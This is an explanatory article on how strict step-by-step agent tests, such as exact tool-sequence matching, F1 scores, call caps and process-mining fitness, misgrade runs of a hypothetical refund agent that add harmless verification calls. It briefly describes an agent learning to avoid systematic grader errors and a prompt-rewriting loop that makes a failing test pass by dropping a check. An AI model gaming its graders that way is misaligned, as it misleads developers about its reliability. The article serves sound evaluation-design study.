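# How strict step-by-step specifications penalise AI agents for extra checking

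## Agents, expected steps and extra checks

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools over several steps. A tool is software the model can operate, such as a database query, a web search or a payment service, and a tool call is one request to it. The model reads what the tool returns, chooses its next call, and continues until it decides the task is finished. *Chronicle* (2026), a paper on reproducing agent failures, lists issuing refunds, submitting trades and deleting files among the things agents do this way. Because a wrong call can lose money or data, developers test an agent before they release it, and again when they change its instructions or underlying model.

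A common kind of test checks whether an agent's tool calls match a fixed sequence or stay within a maximum number of steps. Such tests are easy to run and interpret, but an agent can lose marks for doing more than the sequence requires. An agent that re-reads a customer's record before changing it has done nothing wrong, yet its calls no longer match. If developers train the agent on that result, or use it to choose between models, they may end up with an agent that checks less.

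### Traces, graders and results

An agent's trace is the ordered record of the tool calls it made in one run. A trace is also called a trajectory or transcript, and some writers include the model's reasoning and messages in it. A grader is the program, model or person that decides whether a run passes or gives it a score. OpenAI's *Trace grading*, a page of developer documentation, presents scoring traces as a way to identify regressions. A regression is a change for the worse between two versions of an agent, but developers also use the word for whatever a test reports as one, even if the agent has not become worse.

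Graders can look at the path or at the result. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript of a run from its outcome, the final state of the environment. If a flight-booking agent writes that the flight is booked, that message is part of the transcript, and the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. A tutorial from LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, shows how to grade both the path and the final answer. It tests a support agent for an online music store, and each test question comes with an expected answer and an expected path. When a customer asks for a full refund on invoice 237, the expected answer is a message confirming a refund of $0.99, and the expected path is a hand-over to the refund part of the agent followed by the refund step. One grader compares the answers, and another counts how many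 of the expected steps the agent took.

### Why developers write down expected steps

The most common reason to specify an agent's expected steps is to catch regressions. *Why evaluate agents*, the testing guide for Google's Agent Development Kit, describes the expected path as "the ground truth". Developers can record a run they have verified, which the guide calls a "golden baseline", and compare later versions with it. For automated regression tests, the guide recommends exact matching of tool calls because it is fast and predictable, and the default setting requires a 100% match. The guide also warns that pass-or-fail assertions often suit agents badly because models vary from run to run, so the default is stricter than this advice suggests. Anthropic recommends that regression suites pass at nearly 100%, so that any decline signals a fault. Even a few wrongly failed runs in such a suite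 will look like a fault in the agent.

Other expected steps are mandatory. LangChain recommends strict matching where a developer needs to enforce a sequence, such as a policy lookup before the agent authorises an action. *AgentTrustCI* (Gupta, 2026) describes a Java test framework built around the same concern. The framework covers path faults such as a skipped lookup, an update made before the required read, and a repeated call to a tool that the agent may use only once. The final answer can be correct despite any of these faults.

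A wasted tool call also adds to the cost of every later turn, because its result stays in the text that the model processes each time. *CARE-PO* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examined 221 traces from two sizes of the Qwen3.5 model on GAIA, a benchmark of long tasks with several tools. In 82.8% of the traces, a judge model found at least one call that the agent could have dropped or merged with its neighbour, and it considered 68.0% of all calls removable. Developers respond with various limits, such as a step budget, which is a number of steps or calls beyond which a run fails or loses score. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives sample tests that fail a run when its tool sequence departs from a stored one, or when it uses over 20% more tokens (the units of text that a model processes) than the stored run. *ASTRA* (2026) includes a prompt for a grading model that scores a tool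 call 0 if it repeatedly retrieves information the agent already has.

A single list serves all these purposes badly. The rule "look up the policy first" concerns two calls, but a developer who writes it as an exact sequence also forbids every other call, including those nobody considered. Anthropic found checks on specific tool sequences "too rigid", because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers did not anticipate. *DynSTEER* (2026) makes the same criticism of evaluators that rely on a single reference path.

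### The refund example

A customer asks an online shop for a refund. The test's author expects four calls, which form the reference sequence: `look_up_order`, `verify_identity`, `issue_refund` and `send_confirmation`. The shop requires the agent to verify the customer's identity before any money moves, pay only once, and confirm the refund to the customer afterwards. Four runs of the agent depart from the reference sequence.

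| Run | Tool calls, in order | Departure from the reference sequence | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | `look_up_order`, `verify_identity`, `get_refund_history`, `issue_refund`, `look_up_order`, `send_confirmation` | Two added read-only calls | Yes |
| B | `look_up_order`, `issue_refund`, `send_confirmation` | No identity check | No |
| C | `look_up_order`, `verify_identity`, `issue_refund`, `issue_refund`, `send_confirmation` | A second refund | No |
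| D | `look_up_order`, `issue_refund`, `verify_identity`, `send_confirmation` | Refund before the identity check | No |

A read-only call fetches information without changing anything, while a write call makes a change. Run A adds two calls, both read-only. Run B has an omission, meaning the agent left out a required step. Run C repeats a write call, and run D makes exactly the right calls but in an order that defeats the purpose of one of them.

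Graders often have to trust a tool's read-only label. Under the Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting models to tools, a tool's developer can mark it as read-only, destructive, or safe to call again with the same arguments. These marks are hints with no guarantee of accuracy, and a dishonest server can label a tool read-only even if it deletes files.

Run A's added calls show whether the shop has already refunded this customer and whether the new refund went through. They guard against an ordinary failure in which a payment request succeeds, the reply gets lost on the network, and the agent tries again. Run C can happen this way. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) simulated such faults in a task where the agent had to activate a customer's account and send one welcome message. At the highest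 fault level, agents that simply retried produced duplicate effects in 72% of 25 runs, compared with 20% when a read-only check of the actual state came before any retry. Software wrapped around the tools made the check, so the experiment does not show that agents make such checks well by themselves. A re-read can also mislead, since some databases keep returning old data for a while after a change.

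A grader that inspected only the final records would find a processed refund and a sent confirmation in all four runs. It could catch run C by counting the payments, but B and D leave the same refund as a proper run, so detecting them requires checking the path. Anthropic has doubts about rigid sequences, but it includes path rules in its own sample test for a refund agent. To pass, the agent must leave a resolved ticket and a processed refund, make calls that verify identity, pay out at most $100 and send a confirmation, and take no more than ten turns.

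### False rejection and false acceptance

A grader makes a false rejection when it fails a valid run and a false acceptance when it passes a faulty one. A grader that requires the exact reference sequence falsely rejects run A, and one that checks only for a processed refund falsely accepts runs B, C and D.

Most papers use the terms "false positive" and "false negative" instead, but research on training and research on testing apply them to opposite errors. In training, where the positive event is a reward, *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of the automatic checkers that supply rewards to language models, defines a false positive as a reward for an incorrect response and a false negative as the rejection of a correct one. The positive event in software testing is an alarm, so *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues,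 2026) uses "false positive" for a test failure that reveals a bug in the test and not in the code. If an exact-match grader fails run A, that is a false negative by the first paper's definition and a false positive by the second's.

A single test can make both errors. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) describes "fault-enforcing" tests, which pass on faulty code and then raise a false alarm when someone fixes the fault. Recorded reference sequences carry the same risk. If the shop had recorded its reference sequence from an agent that behaved as in run B, run B would pass, and an improved agent that verified the customer's identity would fail.

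Two fractions describe how well a grader does:

- Tolerance is the share of valid runs that the grader accepts, or 1 minus the rate of false rejection.
- Sensitivity is the share of faulty runs that the grader catches, or 1 minus the rate of false acceptance.

Neither sensitivity nor tolerance means much without the other. Gupta tested the AgentTrustCI framework on 55 invented cases, 30 of them faulty and 25 valid. Together, its checks classified every case correctly, so both fractions were 100%. This is weak evidence about real agents, since Gupta wrote the cases to exercise those checks. A check that the final answer was not empty also had a tolerance of 100%, but its sensitivity was zero. Measuring both fractions requires both faulty and valid runs, so developers who test a grader only on known faults learn nothing about its tolerance. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), which tests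 reward checkers, reports the false-negative rate as not applicable when a test set contains no correct answers.

The Youden index, which Gupta and Joshi use for reward checkers, is the sum of the two fractions minus 1. A value of 1 means the grader makes no errors, while 0 means it accepts valid and faulty runs equally often, so its verdicts don't help tell them apart.

Tolerance depends on the agent as well as on the grader, and a test can show a regression for that reason alone. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent produces 80 valid and 20 faulty runs out of 100, and that 20 of the valid runs contain an extra check. An exact-match grader that rejects every faulty run passes 60 runs, so its tolerance is 60/80, or 75%. The next version of the agent also produces 80 valid runs, but 50 of them contain an extra check. The same grader now passes 30 runs, so its tolerance drops to 37.5%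 and the developer sees the pass rate fall by half.

### What counts as an extra check

An extra check is a step that confirms something, breaks no rule of the task, and is not in the reference sequence. The simplest example is reading a record again. An agent might also run a program's tests a second time, ask the user before taking a step that is hard to undo, or do a dry run, which shows what a command would do without doing it.

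A trace does not always show whether a step breaks a rule. Opening a stranger's order, for example, is read-only but may still breach the shop's privacy policy. In one of Gupta's cases, a user asks for the details of a product whose number is known. The agent searches the catalogue, then fetches the product and describes it correctly. The test fails it because the expected path contains only the fetch, even though the search tool is on the case's list of allowed tools. Gupta leaves the workflow's owner to decide whether the added search is acceptable, and two other cases in the same collection accept an added read and a repeated one. Gupta deliberately labelled the failed case as a fault. Without such a label, as in an ordinary test file, a reader cannot tell whether the test's author objects to the search or never thought of it.

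Some checks are worth making. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) built a program that inspects shell commands before they run. It caught 95.8% of the invalid commands in a set of 9,930, but also wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones.

An extra step is not necessarily a cautious one. In *Redundant Checks Before Action*, Yin (2026) gave a model a simulated door, a register showing which key was enabled, and an optional inspection that could only repeat what the register already showed. The model inspected first in 14 of 48 sessions, but in none of 48 when a short, irrelevant exchange about penguins came before the task. Every door opened, and the model used the same key in both sessions of each matched pair. In three of the 14 inspections, it had already named the right key before it looked. In a follow-up with a simpler door, the model checked first in 9 of 12 sessions when the inspection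 tool was at the top of the menu, and in 1 of 12 when the opening tool was. This looks more like a habit triggered by the layout of the prompt than like prudence, though the experiment covers one model and one family of Chinese-language prompts, in a setting where checking could not help.

Ye and colleagues also class some checking as waste, using the term over-verification for an agent that keeps confirming a fact when it already has enough information to finish. Near-identical repeats of earlier calls were worse. They appeared in 116 of the 183 traces with removable calls, and 68.1% of those 116 traces ended in a wrong answer. However, the measure tends to count against checks, because the judge marks a call as removable if the evidence for the answer survives without it. A check that found nothing wrong will usually look removable, even though the agent could not have known the result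 beforehand.

Run A is valid, but no better than a run that follows the reference sequence exactly. A shop might reasonably decide that two more lookups per refund cost too much, but a test that records run A as a failed refund, or as a decline in the agent's reliability, does not measure that cost.

### From the specification to the agent's behaviour

The harm, if it occurs, develops in stages. The author writes the four-call list. The grader compares run A with the list and finds two extra calls. It marks the run as a failure, or as a regression if the previous version didn't make those calls. The developer then tells the agent to avoid unnecessary lookups, goes back to the older model, or uses the verdict as a reward in training. The next version of the agent makes fewer checks, and may skip some that a later customer needs.

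There are reasons to take the last two links seriously. Anthropic warns that "One-sided evals create one-sided optimization". For example, tests that only check whether an agent searches the web when it should may produce an agent that searches for almost everything. A suite that penalises added calls and contains no task in which a check prevents a mistake is one-sided in the other direction. Gupta and Joshi distinguish random grading errors from systematic ones, which depend on some property of the response. A model can learn to avoid systematic errors but not random ones. Rejecting every run with an extra lookup is a systematic error, and the agent can avoid it by skipping the lookup.

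A developer who opens the trace of run A may see that the list of expected steps is at fault and correct it instead of changing the agent. But when the verdict is used directly as a training reward, the trace may go unread.

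## How graders compare a run with the expected steps

Whether run A fails depends on how the grader compares it with the reference sequence. Some matching rules in testing tools reject any added call, some ignore added calls, and others deduct points for them. Two tools may also use nearly the same name for rules that treat run A differently.

### Exact, in-order and any-order matching

Exact matching passes a run only if the agent made the expected calls in the expected order, with nothing added or left out. It is the default in Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK). ADK's *Evaluation Criteria* explains that the kit scores each turn of a conversation 1 or 0, averages the scores, and compares the average with a threshold. In a one-turn test the average can only be 0 or 1, so a threshold of 0.8 is as strict as a threshold of 1. An agent that makes all the expected calls plus one extra lookup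 scores 0, although Google's tutorial *Evaluating Agents with ADK* describes 0.8 as an "80% match".

LangChain's *How to evaluate your agent with trajectory evaluations* describes a similar mode, called `strict`, in the `agentevals` package. The package's download page, PyPI's *AgentEvals*, gives an example in which a user asks about the weather in San Francisco and the expected path contains a single weather call. The agent also consults a second forecast service and gives essentially the expected answer, but its score is `False`.

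In-order matching with gaps requires all the expected calls in the right order and allows other calls between them. ADK's `IN_ORDER` setting, the in-order metric in Google Cloud's *Evaluate Gen AI agents* and the relaxed mode in Gupta's framework all work this way. IBM uses a similar criterion for agents built on watsonx Orchestrate. These agents must make all required calls in the correct order with the expected inputs. Run A passes under in-order matching with gaps, while runs B and D fail. Run C also passes, because the rule allows the second refund as an extra call.

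Any-order matching ignores the order of the steps. ADK recommends its `ANY_ORDER` setting for cases where order doesn't matter, such as an agent that issues five search queries. In the refund example, this setting accepts run D, which pays the customer before checking who they are. Unlike `ANY_ORDER`, LangChain's `unordered` mode requires the same set of calls, so it rejects run A but still accepts run D. LangChain's mode for allowing extra calls is `superset`.

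Pydantic's *Agentic Evaluators*, the documentation for a set of Python testing tools, describes `ToolCorrectness`, another check that ignores order. It rejects unlisted calls unless the developer sets `allow_extra` to true.

| Matching rule | Run A (valid) | Run B (no identity check) | Run C (two refunds) | Run D (refund before check) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
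| Any order, no extra calls | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| In order, extra calls allowed | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Any order, extra calls allowed | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |

None of these rules grades all four runs correctly. Exact matching rejects every faulty run but also rejects the valid one, and the rules that accept run A also accept the double refund. Gupta's framework can catch the double refund with a separate rule that limits a particular tool to one call.

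LangChain also offers a `subset` mode, which it recommends for checking efficiency. This mode forbids calls outside the reference but doesn't require every call in it. Run A fails because it looks up the refund history, which is not in the reference, while run B passes even though it skips the identity check.

Some tools compare the arguments of each call as well as its name. By default, LangChain treats two calls as equal only if their arguments are identical, so a request for "san francisco" does not match one for "San Francisco" unless the developer supplies a looser comparison. This default also applies in `superset` mode, which can accept any number of extra calls but still reject a valid run because of a difference in capitalisation. The sequence checks from Pydantic and Gupta compare only tool names, so they would accept a refund on the wrong order unless another check examined the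 arguments.

In Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, a language model can judge the path using the developer's rubric. The judge can call helper functions for exact, in-order and any-order matching, but the rubric determines how an extra call affects the score. One sample rubric gives full marks when all the required steps appear in order. Another gives 1.0 for the minimum necessary steps, 0.7 for "some redundant steps" and 0.4 for many. Run A would probably get full marks from the first rubric and 0.7 from the second. According to *DynSTEER*, judging each step separately, without the context of the whole task, also lets ordinary retries and harmless observations add noise to the score.

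### Precision, recall and F1

A grader can also give partial credit. Pydantic's `TrajectoryMatch` returns a score between 0 and 1, and its default mode, `in_order`, uses the longest common subsequence (LCS) of the trace and the reference. This is the longest list of calls that appears in both in the same order, with or without gaps. Three formulas turn its length into a score:

- Precision = LCS / number of calls in the trace
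- Recall = LCS / number of calls in the reference sequence
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision drops when the agent adds calls, and recall drops when it omits expected ones. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, equals twice the length of the longest common subsequence (LCS) divided by the combined length of the trace and the reference.

In run A, removing the refund history and the second order lookup leaves the four expected calls, so the LCS is 4. The trace has six calls and the reference has four, which gives an F1 of 8/10. In run D, the refund and the identity check are in the wrong order, so the common subsequence can include only one of them, and the LCS is 3.

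| Run | Calls in trace | LCS | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: two added read-only calls | 6 | 4 | 0.667 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| B: no identity check | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.857 |
| C: two refunds | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.889 |
| D: refund before identity check | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The valid run (A) scores below both the run that skipped the identity check (B) and the run that paid twice (C). No pass mark can fix this, because runs B and C also pass at any mark low enough for run A to pass. Suppose the shop's current agent follows the reference exactly and scores 1, and two candidate replacements behave like runs A and B. Both look like regressions, but a developer who chooses the smaller drop in score will pick the agent that never verifies identity.

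The result also holds for references of other lengths. With a reference of n calls, a run with k added calls has an F1 score of 2n/(2n + k), and a run that omits one step scores 2(n − 1)/(2n − 1). One added call lowers the score less than one omission does, but two added calls lower it more if the reference has at least three calls. F1 also gives every call the same weight, so forgetting the confirmation message lowers the score as much as skipping the identity check.

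Pydantic states that extra calls reduce precision, but its `in_order` mode is easy to confuse with ADK's `IN_ORDER`, which doesn't penalise them. A developer who moves a test between the two tools may not notice that extra calls now affect the score differently. Pydantic's `any_order` mode calculates F1 without regard to sequence, so runs A, B and C keep the same scores, while run D rises to 1.0.

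Reporting precision and recall separately distinguishes added steps from missing ones, which F1 combines into one score. In the table, a recall of 1 means that every expected call took place in order. The in-order rule with gaps requires only this, so a developer using it would accept runs A and C and reject B and D. Workflow conformance checking, which compares records of business processes with a model of the workflow, also combines added and missing steps in a measure called alignment fitness.

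Google Cloud offers precision and recall as separate metrics, but defines precision differently, as the number of calls in the trace that also appear in the reference, divided by the length of the trace. Taken literally, this definition counts both refunds in run C as correct, because `issue_refund` is on the list. Run A has a precision of 5/6, because only its refund history call is not on the list, and the three faulty runs all have a precision of 1. Run B's recall is below 1 because of its omission, but runs C and D get perfect scores on both metrics.

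### Limits on calls and turns

A cap checks only how many tool calls the agent made, not which ones. Pydantic's `MaxToolCalls` fails a run that exceeds a chosen number, which is five in one example in its documentation. With that limit, run A fails because it has six calls, while runs B, C and D pass with three, five and four. Run A is the only valid run of the four, but it is also the longest, so any cap that accepts it accepts the others too.

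Pydantic's own sample test for a refund agent is stricter. It checks that the refund call contains the right order number, and allows at most four tool calls and two requests to the model. An agent that reads the order before deciding whether to refund it needs at least three requests: one to call the lookup tool, one to call the refund tool, and one to write the reply. With only two, the agent has to choose all its tool calls before it sees any results. The limit would therefore fail any agent that reads the order first, although Pydantic describes the sample as checking for "a reasonable number of steps".

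Failed calls count towards `MaxToolCalls` by default, although the same library leaves them out of `TrajectoryMatch`. A payment request that times out counts against the limit, so the agent has fewer calls left to check whether the payment went through. Calls by sub-agents, which handle parts of the task for the main agent, count as well.

ADK reports tool calls, model calls, tokens and elapsed time for every test, but it never uses these figures to pass or fail a run, and a developer who tries to set a threshold on one gets an error. ADK suggests using the tool-call count to see whether a new instruction or model has made the agent call more tools. In the refund shop, the report would show that run A made two more calls than the reference, and the shop could decide whether the extra checks were worthwhile.

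A limit well above the normal length of a run can stop an agent that is stuck in a loop without affecting ordinary checks. A limit close to the length of the reference sequence mostly measures how closely the agent follows the reference.

### How a reference sequence comes to be written

A developer can write a reference sequence by hand, but recording one is often easier. In ADK's web interface, a developer chats with the agent and clicks "Add current session" to save the conversation as a test. For conformance tests, which compare the agent with stored interactions, ADK has a command that generates the baseline files from a run, and Google advises against writing them by hand. In its tutorial, Google calls a recorded dataset "a snapshot of your agent performing correctly" and tells developers to inspect the trace before saving it, in case the agent reached the right answer by luck.

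Inspection can show that the recorded run was good, but not that every step was necessary or that a different step would have been wrong. If the agent happened to look up the order before the customer's identity, an exact-match test will require that sequence from then on, even if the shop has no preference. If every tool worked during the recording, the agent had little reason to re-read anything, so the test will probably reject a re-read even when a tool later fails.

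A sample test set in ADK's documentation includes a chance result as an expected answer. The user asks the agent to roll a 19-sided die, and the expected answer is "I rolled a 17." ADK's default test compares the words in the two answers and requires a score of at least 0.8. If the agent rolls any other number and reports it correctly in the same wording, three of the four words match, so the answer scores 0.75 and fails.

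Tests that check the whole path against a stored run often go by the name of golden-trajectory tests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* combines this check with a limit on tokens. Applied to the refund shop, with an invented token count, the test would look roughly like this:

```python
golden_tools = ["look_up_order", "verify_identity",
                "issue_refund", "send_confirmation"]
golden_tokens = 4000

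def test_refund():
    run = agent.run("Please refund order 1001")
    assert [call.tool for call in run.calls] == golden_tools
    assert run.tokens <= 1.2 * golden_tokens
```

The first assertion fails all four runs, and its output does not show which changes made the agent worse. Run A could still fail without that assertion. If token use rose only in proportion to the number of calls, run A would use 50% more tokens than the stored run, well over the 20% allowance.

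Hand-written lists of expected steps can also penalise checking. In a hand-written test from Google's tutorial, a customer asks for a refund on order ORD-102 because it arrived damaged, and the expected path is a single call to `issue_refund`. An agent that looked anything up first, or replied with a question before issuing the refund, would score 0 under exact matching. Google notes that a more complex test would include steps to verify the order and calculate the refund. Another test in the same file has an expected answer that lists ORD-102 as already refunded, probably because someone copied it from a session after the refund. If the test data also showed the order as refunded, an agent that checked it and declined to refund it again would fail, while one that issued the refund without checking would pass.

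The tutorial also shows a path test working as intended. When the agent skips the order lookup and goes straight to the refund, the score drops to 0, and Google advises the developer to add an instruction requiring the lookup. When an answer is correct but worded differently, Google recommends changing the threshold or the metric and leaving the agent's instructions alone. The tutorial has no equivalent example of a path that fails because of a harmless extra call.

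Developers could avoid many of these failures by updating the reference whenever the agent changes, but that would defeat the purpose of a regression test. Gupta warns that automatically replacing expectations with the latest behaviour makes regressions indistinguishable from approved changes, and recommends a review before any new recording becomes the reference. Reviewers have no standard method for deciding which differences are acceptable. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) lists formally defining an acceptable trajectory as an open problem in agent testing.

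### Anthropic's and Google's advice on tool sequences

Anthropic's January 2026 guide describes fixed tool sequences as too rigid and recommends that developers usually grade "what the agent produced, not the path it took". The path rules in its sample refund test require three tools, including one that verifies identity, but don't specify an order or forbid other tools. With the tool names adjusted, runs A, C and D would pass this part of the test, but run B would not. The test would need another rule to fail runs C and D.

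The sample's ten-turn limit is also looser than Pydantic's. Run A's six calls would fit within it even if each took a separate turn, though a careful agent could still exceed it by asking a confused customer several questions. The exact number seems to matter little, since Anthropic describes the requirement as fewer than ten turns in its prose but sets a maximum of ten in the configuration. The sample also records the number of tool calls and tokens, but does not make them conditions for passing. Anthropic presents the configuration as an illustration, and notes that tests of conversational agents typically use a model to judge both the communication and whether the agent reached the goal.

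Google engineers Mullen and Gunderman (2026) give similar advice in *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*. They recommend strict assertions for simple tasks with one optimal solution. For more complex tasks, where a model may take an unexpected but correct path, they advise developers to judge whether the steps solved the problem safely instead of requiring a rigid tool sequence.

Even their strict assertions are narrower than a golden-trajectory test. In their sample code, a user asks about the weather and the test checks only that the agent called the web search tool, so other calls don't affect the result. Several of the behaviours they suggest testing are checks, such as running a validator after changing a build file or asking a question when an instruction is unclear, so these tests fail an agent for checking too little.

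Mullen and Gunderman also advise against blocking a code change because of a single run, since a model's behaviour varies between runs, and recommend tracking pass rates over many runs. ADK's conformance tests are intended for stricter use, in which a team can run them on every proposed change and block any that alters the agent's expected behaviour. Averaging over many runs helps with random variation, but it would not help an agent that makes the same harmless check every time, because an exact-match test would fail every run.

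The choice of assertion matters more when nobody reads the failures. Mullen and Gunderman describe a loop in which a language model rewrites its own system prompt (the standing instructions it receives) until a failing test passes. If the test requires a web search, the loop should produce an agent that searches, but if it is the exact-match test that run A failed, the loop could succeed by telling the agent not to check the refund history.

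### When exact matching is defensible

ADK recommends exact matching when the developer considers any deviation a failure, including a different argument. This can be reasonable, for example when each lookup costs money or exposes personal data, or when an approved procedure lists every permitted action. In such cases an unlisted read breaks a rule of the task, so it is not an extra check in the sense used here, and the test should reject it. Strands Agents' *Deterministic evaluators* recommends exact, code-based checks for regression tests and for cases with objective, well-defined criteria.

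The reason can also be technical. If a test uses stored tool results instead of calling live tools, an unexpected call may have no stored result, and the run cannot meaningfully continue. The test can detect that the agent has left the recorded path, but not whether the new path would have worked.

The need to do steps in order is a weaker argument for exact matching. Google's tutorial gives the example of a shop that should verify a refund before issuing it, but in-order matching enforces that rule and still allows other calls.

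Exact matching can still be useful for flagging changes, provided that a person reads the trace before judging the change. Anthropic recommends reading transcripts because they show whether the agent made a real mistake or the grader rejected a valid solution. This review takes more work as the number of harmless changes grows, and a team that sees many of them may stop reading the traces carefully.

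## How workflow conformance checking treats added steps

Businesses and hospitals compared recorded work with written procedures long before anyone tested AI agents this way. Conformance checking makes the comparison systematic by checking an event log against a model of the workflow. It is a branch of process mining, the analysis of activity records kept by business software. An event log holds a trace of the activities in each case, such as one order or one patient. An agent's tool calls fit the same format, with each run as a case and each call as an activity.

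*A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (Rehse, Grohs and colleagues, 2025) explains that organisations use conformance checking to look for improvements as well as breaches of rules. *Computational Complexity of Alignments* (Schwanen and van der Aalst, 2026) points out that a deviation from the model can reveal a best practice that nobody thought of when designing the process. The standard methods nevertheless turn deviations into a fitness score between 0 and 1, where 1 is a perfect fit between the trace and the model, and an added step usually lowers that score.

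### Token replay

Anne Rozinat and Wil van der Aalst developed token replay in the 2000s. It represents the workflow as a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move from place to place as the work advances. Each activity consumes a token from the place before it and produces one in the place after it. If an activity happens when its token is not there, the method supplies the missing token and counts it. Tokens left over at the end count as remaining. The usual formula is:

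Fitness = ½ × (1 − missing / consumed) + ½ × (1 − remaining / produced)

Run B in the refund example skips the identity check, so the refund lacks the token it needs and the token from the order lookup is left over. Including the tokens that start and end the process, one of four consumed tokens is missing and one of four produced tokens is left over, for a fitness of 0.75. Replay software commonly ignores calls that are not in the model, such as Run A's refund-history call. With Run A's second order lookup, one of six consumed tokens is missing and one of six produced tokens is left over, for a fitness of 0.83. Run C also scores 0.83, because replay treats a second refund the same as a second lookup.

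Hospitals still use the method. *Utilizing process mining in quality management*, a 2025 case study from radiation oncology, applied it to treatment records and found that most cases had a fitness of 100%. The researchers then used the scores to choose cases for closer review, selecting the few between 60% and 70%.

### Alignments and fitness

Rehse and colleagues describe alignments as the current state of the art. An alignment is the cheapest way to match a trace to a path that the model permits. It goes through the trace and the path together and makes one of three moves at each point:

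- A synchronous move matches a step in the trace with the same step in the model.
- A log move covers a step that is in the trace but not in the model's path. This is an added step.
- A model move covers a step that is in the model's path but not in the trace. This is a missing step.

Synchronous moves are free, while each log or model move has a cost. The algorithm searches for the combination with the lowest total. With unit costs, where every log or model move costs 1, run A aligns with the four-call reference like this:

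| Run A | Model | Move | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| `look_up_order` | `look_up_order` | Synchronous | 0 |
| `verify_identity` | `verify_identity` | Synchronous | 0 |
| `get_refund_history` | – | Log | 1 |
| `issue_refund` | `issue_refund` | Synchronous | 0 |
| `look_up_order` | – | Log | 1 |
| `send_confirmation` | `send_confirmation` | Synchronous | 0 |

Run B needs only one costly move:

| Run B | Model | Move | Cost |
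|---|---|---|---|
| `look_up_order` | `look_up_order` | Synchronous | 0 |
| – | `verify_identity` | Model | 1 |
| `issue_refund` | `issue_refund` | Synchronous | 0 |
| `send_confirmation` | `send_confirmation` | Synchronous | 0 |

The fitness formula divides this cost by the cost of a worst case in which nothing matches:

Fitness = 1 − (cost of the cheapest alignment / cost of the worst case)

In the worst case, every call in the trace is a log move and every step of the model's shortest path is a model move. For run A, that is 6 + 4 = 10 moves, so its fitness is 1 − 2/10 = 0.80. For run B, it is 3 + 4 = 7 moves, so its fitness is 1 − 1/7 ≈ 0.857, again higher than run A's.

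### Why unit-cost fitness equals F1

These match the F1 scores that the two runs received earlier, because the two measures always agree when the model permits a single sequence and every log or model move carries a penalty of 1.

Suppose the trace has m calls and the reference has n. Take any alignment with s synchronous moves. The other m − s calls in the trace must be log moves, and the other n − s steps of the reference must be model moves. The total cost is therefore:

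(m − s) + (n − s) = m + n − 2s

The cheapest alignment is the one with the most synchronous moves. Those moves pick out calls that occur in both sequences in the same order, which makes them a common subsequence. Conversely, any common subsequence gives an alignment, because the calls outside it can all become log or model moves. The largest possible s is therefore the length of the longest common subsequence, L. The worst case costs m + n, so:

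Fitness = 1 − (m + n − 2L) / (m + n) = 2L / (m + n)

The last expression is the F1 formula from the previous section. Schwanen and van der Aalst make a related comparison between alignments and an edit distance that counts only the insertions and deletions needed to turn one sequence into another.

A developer who replaces an F1 grader with alignment software therefore gets the same scores if they keep unit costs and a single reference path. The scores are generally no longer equal once the model permits several paths. If the shop's model allowed any number of lookups between the required steps, run A would match one of its paths exactly and have a fitness of 1.

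A standard edit-distance calculation quickly finds the optimal alignment when the workflow is a single sequence. The search is harder when the workflow has choices and parallel steps. Schwanen and van der Aalst prove that the problem is NP-complete for process trees, a common way to write such workflows, so no known method is fast in every case. This matters little for a workflow as small as a four-step refund.

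### How the choice of costs creates the penalty

Unit costs are only a default. Rafiei, Pourbafrani and van der Aalst (2025), in *Federated Conformance Checking*, note that the cost can depend on the activity, since skipping a payment may be worse than sending too many letters. Suppose the shop assigns a cost of 0 to an added call to `look_up_order` or `get_refund_history` and leaves every other cost at 1, including the cost of omitting the first order lookup.

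| Run | Fitness with unit costs | Fitness with free added lookups |
|---|---|---|
| A: two added read-only calls | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| B: no identity check | 0.857 | 0.833 |
| C: two refunds | 0.889 | 0.875 |
| D: refund before identity check | 0.75 | 0.714 |

Run A's trace is the same in both columns, so its whole penalty came from the costs. It now has the highest score of the four, and with a pass mark of 0.9 it passes and the other three fail. The faulty runs' scores fall slightly because the lookup in each trace no longer adds to the worst-case cost.

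Definitions differ on whether a move can have a cost of zero. Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Structural Conformance of Reasoning using Process Mining*, allow any cost that is not negative, while Rafiei and colleagues require the cost of a log move to be greater than zero. The shop could satisfy both by assigning a cost of 1 to an added lookup and 3 to any other log or model move. Run A would then score 0.917 and run C 0.88. Run A scores higher as long as the cost of an added lookup is less than half that of any other log or model move.

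A small penalty for each lookup also discourages an agent from looking things up endlessly. Without one, an agent that re-read the order 500 times would have perfect fitness. So would an agent that opened a stranger's order, because the alignment compares only the names of the calls. But with any penalty, enough lookups will give a valid run lower fitness than the run that paid twice.

Raising the penalty for omitting a step can miss cases where the agent does the step too late. If skipping `verify_identity` carries a penalty of 10 and every other deviation carries a penalty of 1, run B's score falls to 0.375. In run D, the agent issues the refund before verifying identity, but the run still scores 0.88. The algorithm chooses the explanation with the lowest total penalty, which is that the refund came too early. That takes one log move and one model move on `issue_refund`, so the penalty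 of 10 never applies.

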